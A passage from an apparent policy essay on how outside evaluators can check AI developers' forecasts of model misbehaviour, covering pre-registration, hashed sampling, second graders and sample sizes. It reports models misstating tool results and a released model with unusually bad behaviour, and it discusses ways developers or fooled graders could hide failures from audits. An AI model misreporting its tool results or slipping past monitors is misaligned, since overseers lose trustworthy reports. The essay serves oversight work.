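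Fear of embarrassment makes developers careful only about mistakes that someone would notice. Customers notice when an agent deletes their database, but they can't tell whether a model misstates tool results in 65 or 207 of every 100,000 replies, the increase OpenAI measured from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4.

Commercial pressure can also influence how a developer interprets an unclear result. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of which lacked some exercises designed to teach the model to respect boundaries. The version without them did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs. Employees found that version much more usable, and Anthropic released it. The company now says removing the exercises was a mistake and probably contributed to the model's unusually bad behaviour. It also says its tests before release had not revealed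 misalignment this severe.

A developer's own check therefore deserves more weight when the developer publishes its failures and commits to its choices in advance. OpenAI did much of this voluntarily for its ChatGPT study, but it gave no figures when it later reported that a forecast for its internal coding agents had matched real use.

### Procedures that would require less trust

A developer could make its results easier to verify without handing over its logs. The simplest step would be to send its forecasts to an outside evaluator before release, along with the grader's instructions and the program that draws the sample. The evaluator would then know if the developer later left out an embarrassing forecast.

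Registration doesn't prevent changes, as OpenAI's April update shows, and some changes are improvements. The evaluator could require the developer to score every version, as OpenAI did. It could also ask the developer's data team to send it the real rates first and withhold them from the researchers until the researchers had made their last change.

To prevent the developer from choosing a convenient sample, the two sides could proceed in a fixed order:

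1. The developer lists every eligible session and computes a hash of the list and the records, a short code that changes if anyone alters them.
2. It gives the evaluator the hash and the total number of sessions.
3. The evaluator chooses a random seed, the number that determines which sessions the sampling program picks.
4. The developer runs the program and grades those sessions.

The developer can't predict the seed, so it can't arrange for bad sessions to fall outside the sample. But it could have left those sessions off the list, and the hash would still match. The evaluator should therefore compare the list with an independent record, such as billing data. Users may also delete conversations after the developer makes the list. The developer should report these as missing rather than replace them, since replacements could distort the sample.

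An evaluator could test the list during a visit by choosing 300 sessions at random from the billing data and asking staff to find each one in the logs. If 1% of sessions were missing from the logs, the sample would include at least one of them 95% of the time. The test is much less effective when only failures are missing. If 100,000 sessions included 50 failures and the developer had removed 25 of them, the reported failure rate would be half the true one, but the sample would include a missing session only about 7% of the time.

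Complete records can also be false. When METR investigated the attack on Hugging Face, 7% of the transcripts it examined were spoofed, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. Evaluators may therefore need to compare transcripts with other evidence, such as network logs.

The public must in turn trust the evaluator, especially if it can't publish its evidence. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence it considered most useful from its November report, and that readers therefore have to rely on METR's judgement more than is ideal.

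A second grader, written by the evaluator and preferably based on another company's model, would address the weakness in OpenAI's check. The developer could run both graders on the same sample and have people verify the flagged replies. If the first grader finds 40 real failures, the second finds 30, and 20 appear in both sets, the estimated total is 40 × 30 ÷ 20 = 60. The graders together found 50 different failures, so they probably missed about 10. This calculation assumes that the graders miss failures independently. If the same convincing but false reasoning causes both to miss a failure, the true total will be higher.

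Developers should also publish the share of traffic that each exclusion removes. If a study measures an unsafe rate of 0.1% on 60% of traffic, and the rate is three times as high in the excluded 40%, the overall rate is 0.6 × 0.1% + 0.4 × 0.3% = 0.18%. Readers can't make this rough calculation without the shares. A developer could also run its graders on some of the excluded traffic and publish only the rates, provided that contracts allow it and the developer kept those sessions.

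There is no agreed list of what such a report should contain. OpenAI recommends that outside evaluators disclose the claim they are testing, the tasks, the system, the budget and their checks for distorted results. But it leaves open how they should evaluate misalignment or a model's propensity to misbehave, which are the main things a deployment forecast is meant to measure.

### How many records a check needs

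As with the WildChat sample, an evaluator with 100,000 random records has a 95% chance of seeing at least one example of a failure that occurs in 3 of every 100,000 replies. The chance of seeing none is (1 − 0.00003)^100,000, or about 5%. If the grader catches only half the cases, the evaluator needs 200,000 records to have the same chance.

A single example proves that a failure happens but gives only a very rough idea of its rate. After one case in 100,000 records, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from below 0.1 to about 5.6 per 100,000. An evaluator with this sample could easily dispute a developer's claim that the failure never happens, but not a claim that the rate is 2 per 100,000 rather than 4.

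More demanding checks need much larger samples. OpenAI needed about 700,000 conversations to rule out new kinds of misbehaviour at about the same rate, because it assumed its audit would reliably detect a new kind only after ten cases and allowed for up to ten new kinds. An evaluator would need about 30 million records for a 95% chance of seeing a failure that happens once in ten million conversations. Outside evaluators are unlikely to get that many, so they would still need stress tests or deliberately skewed samples for the rarest failures.
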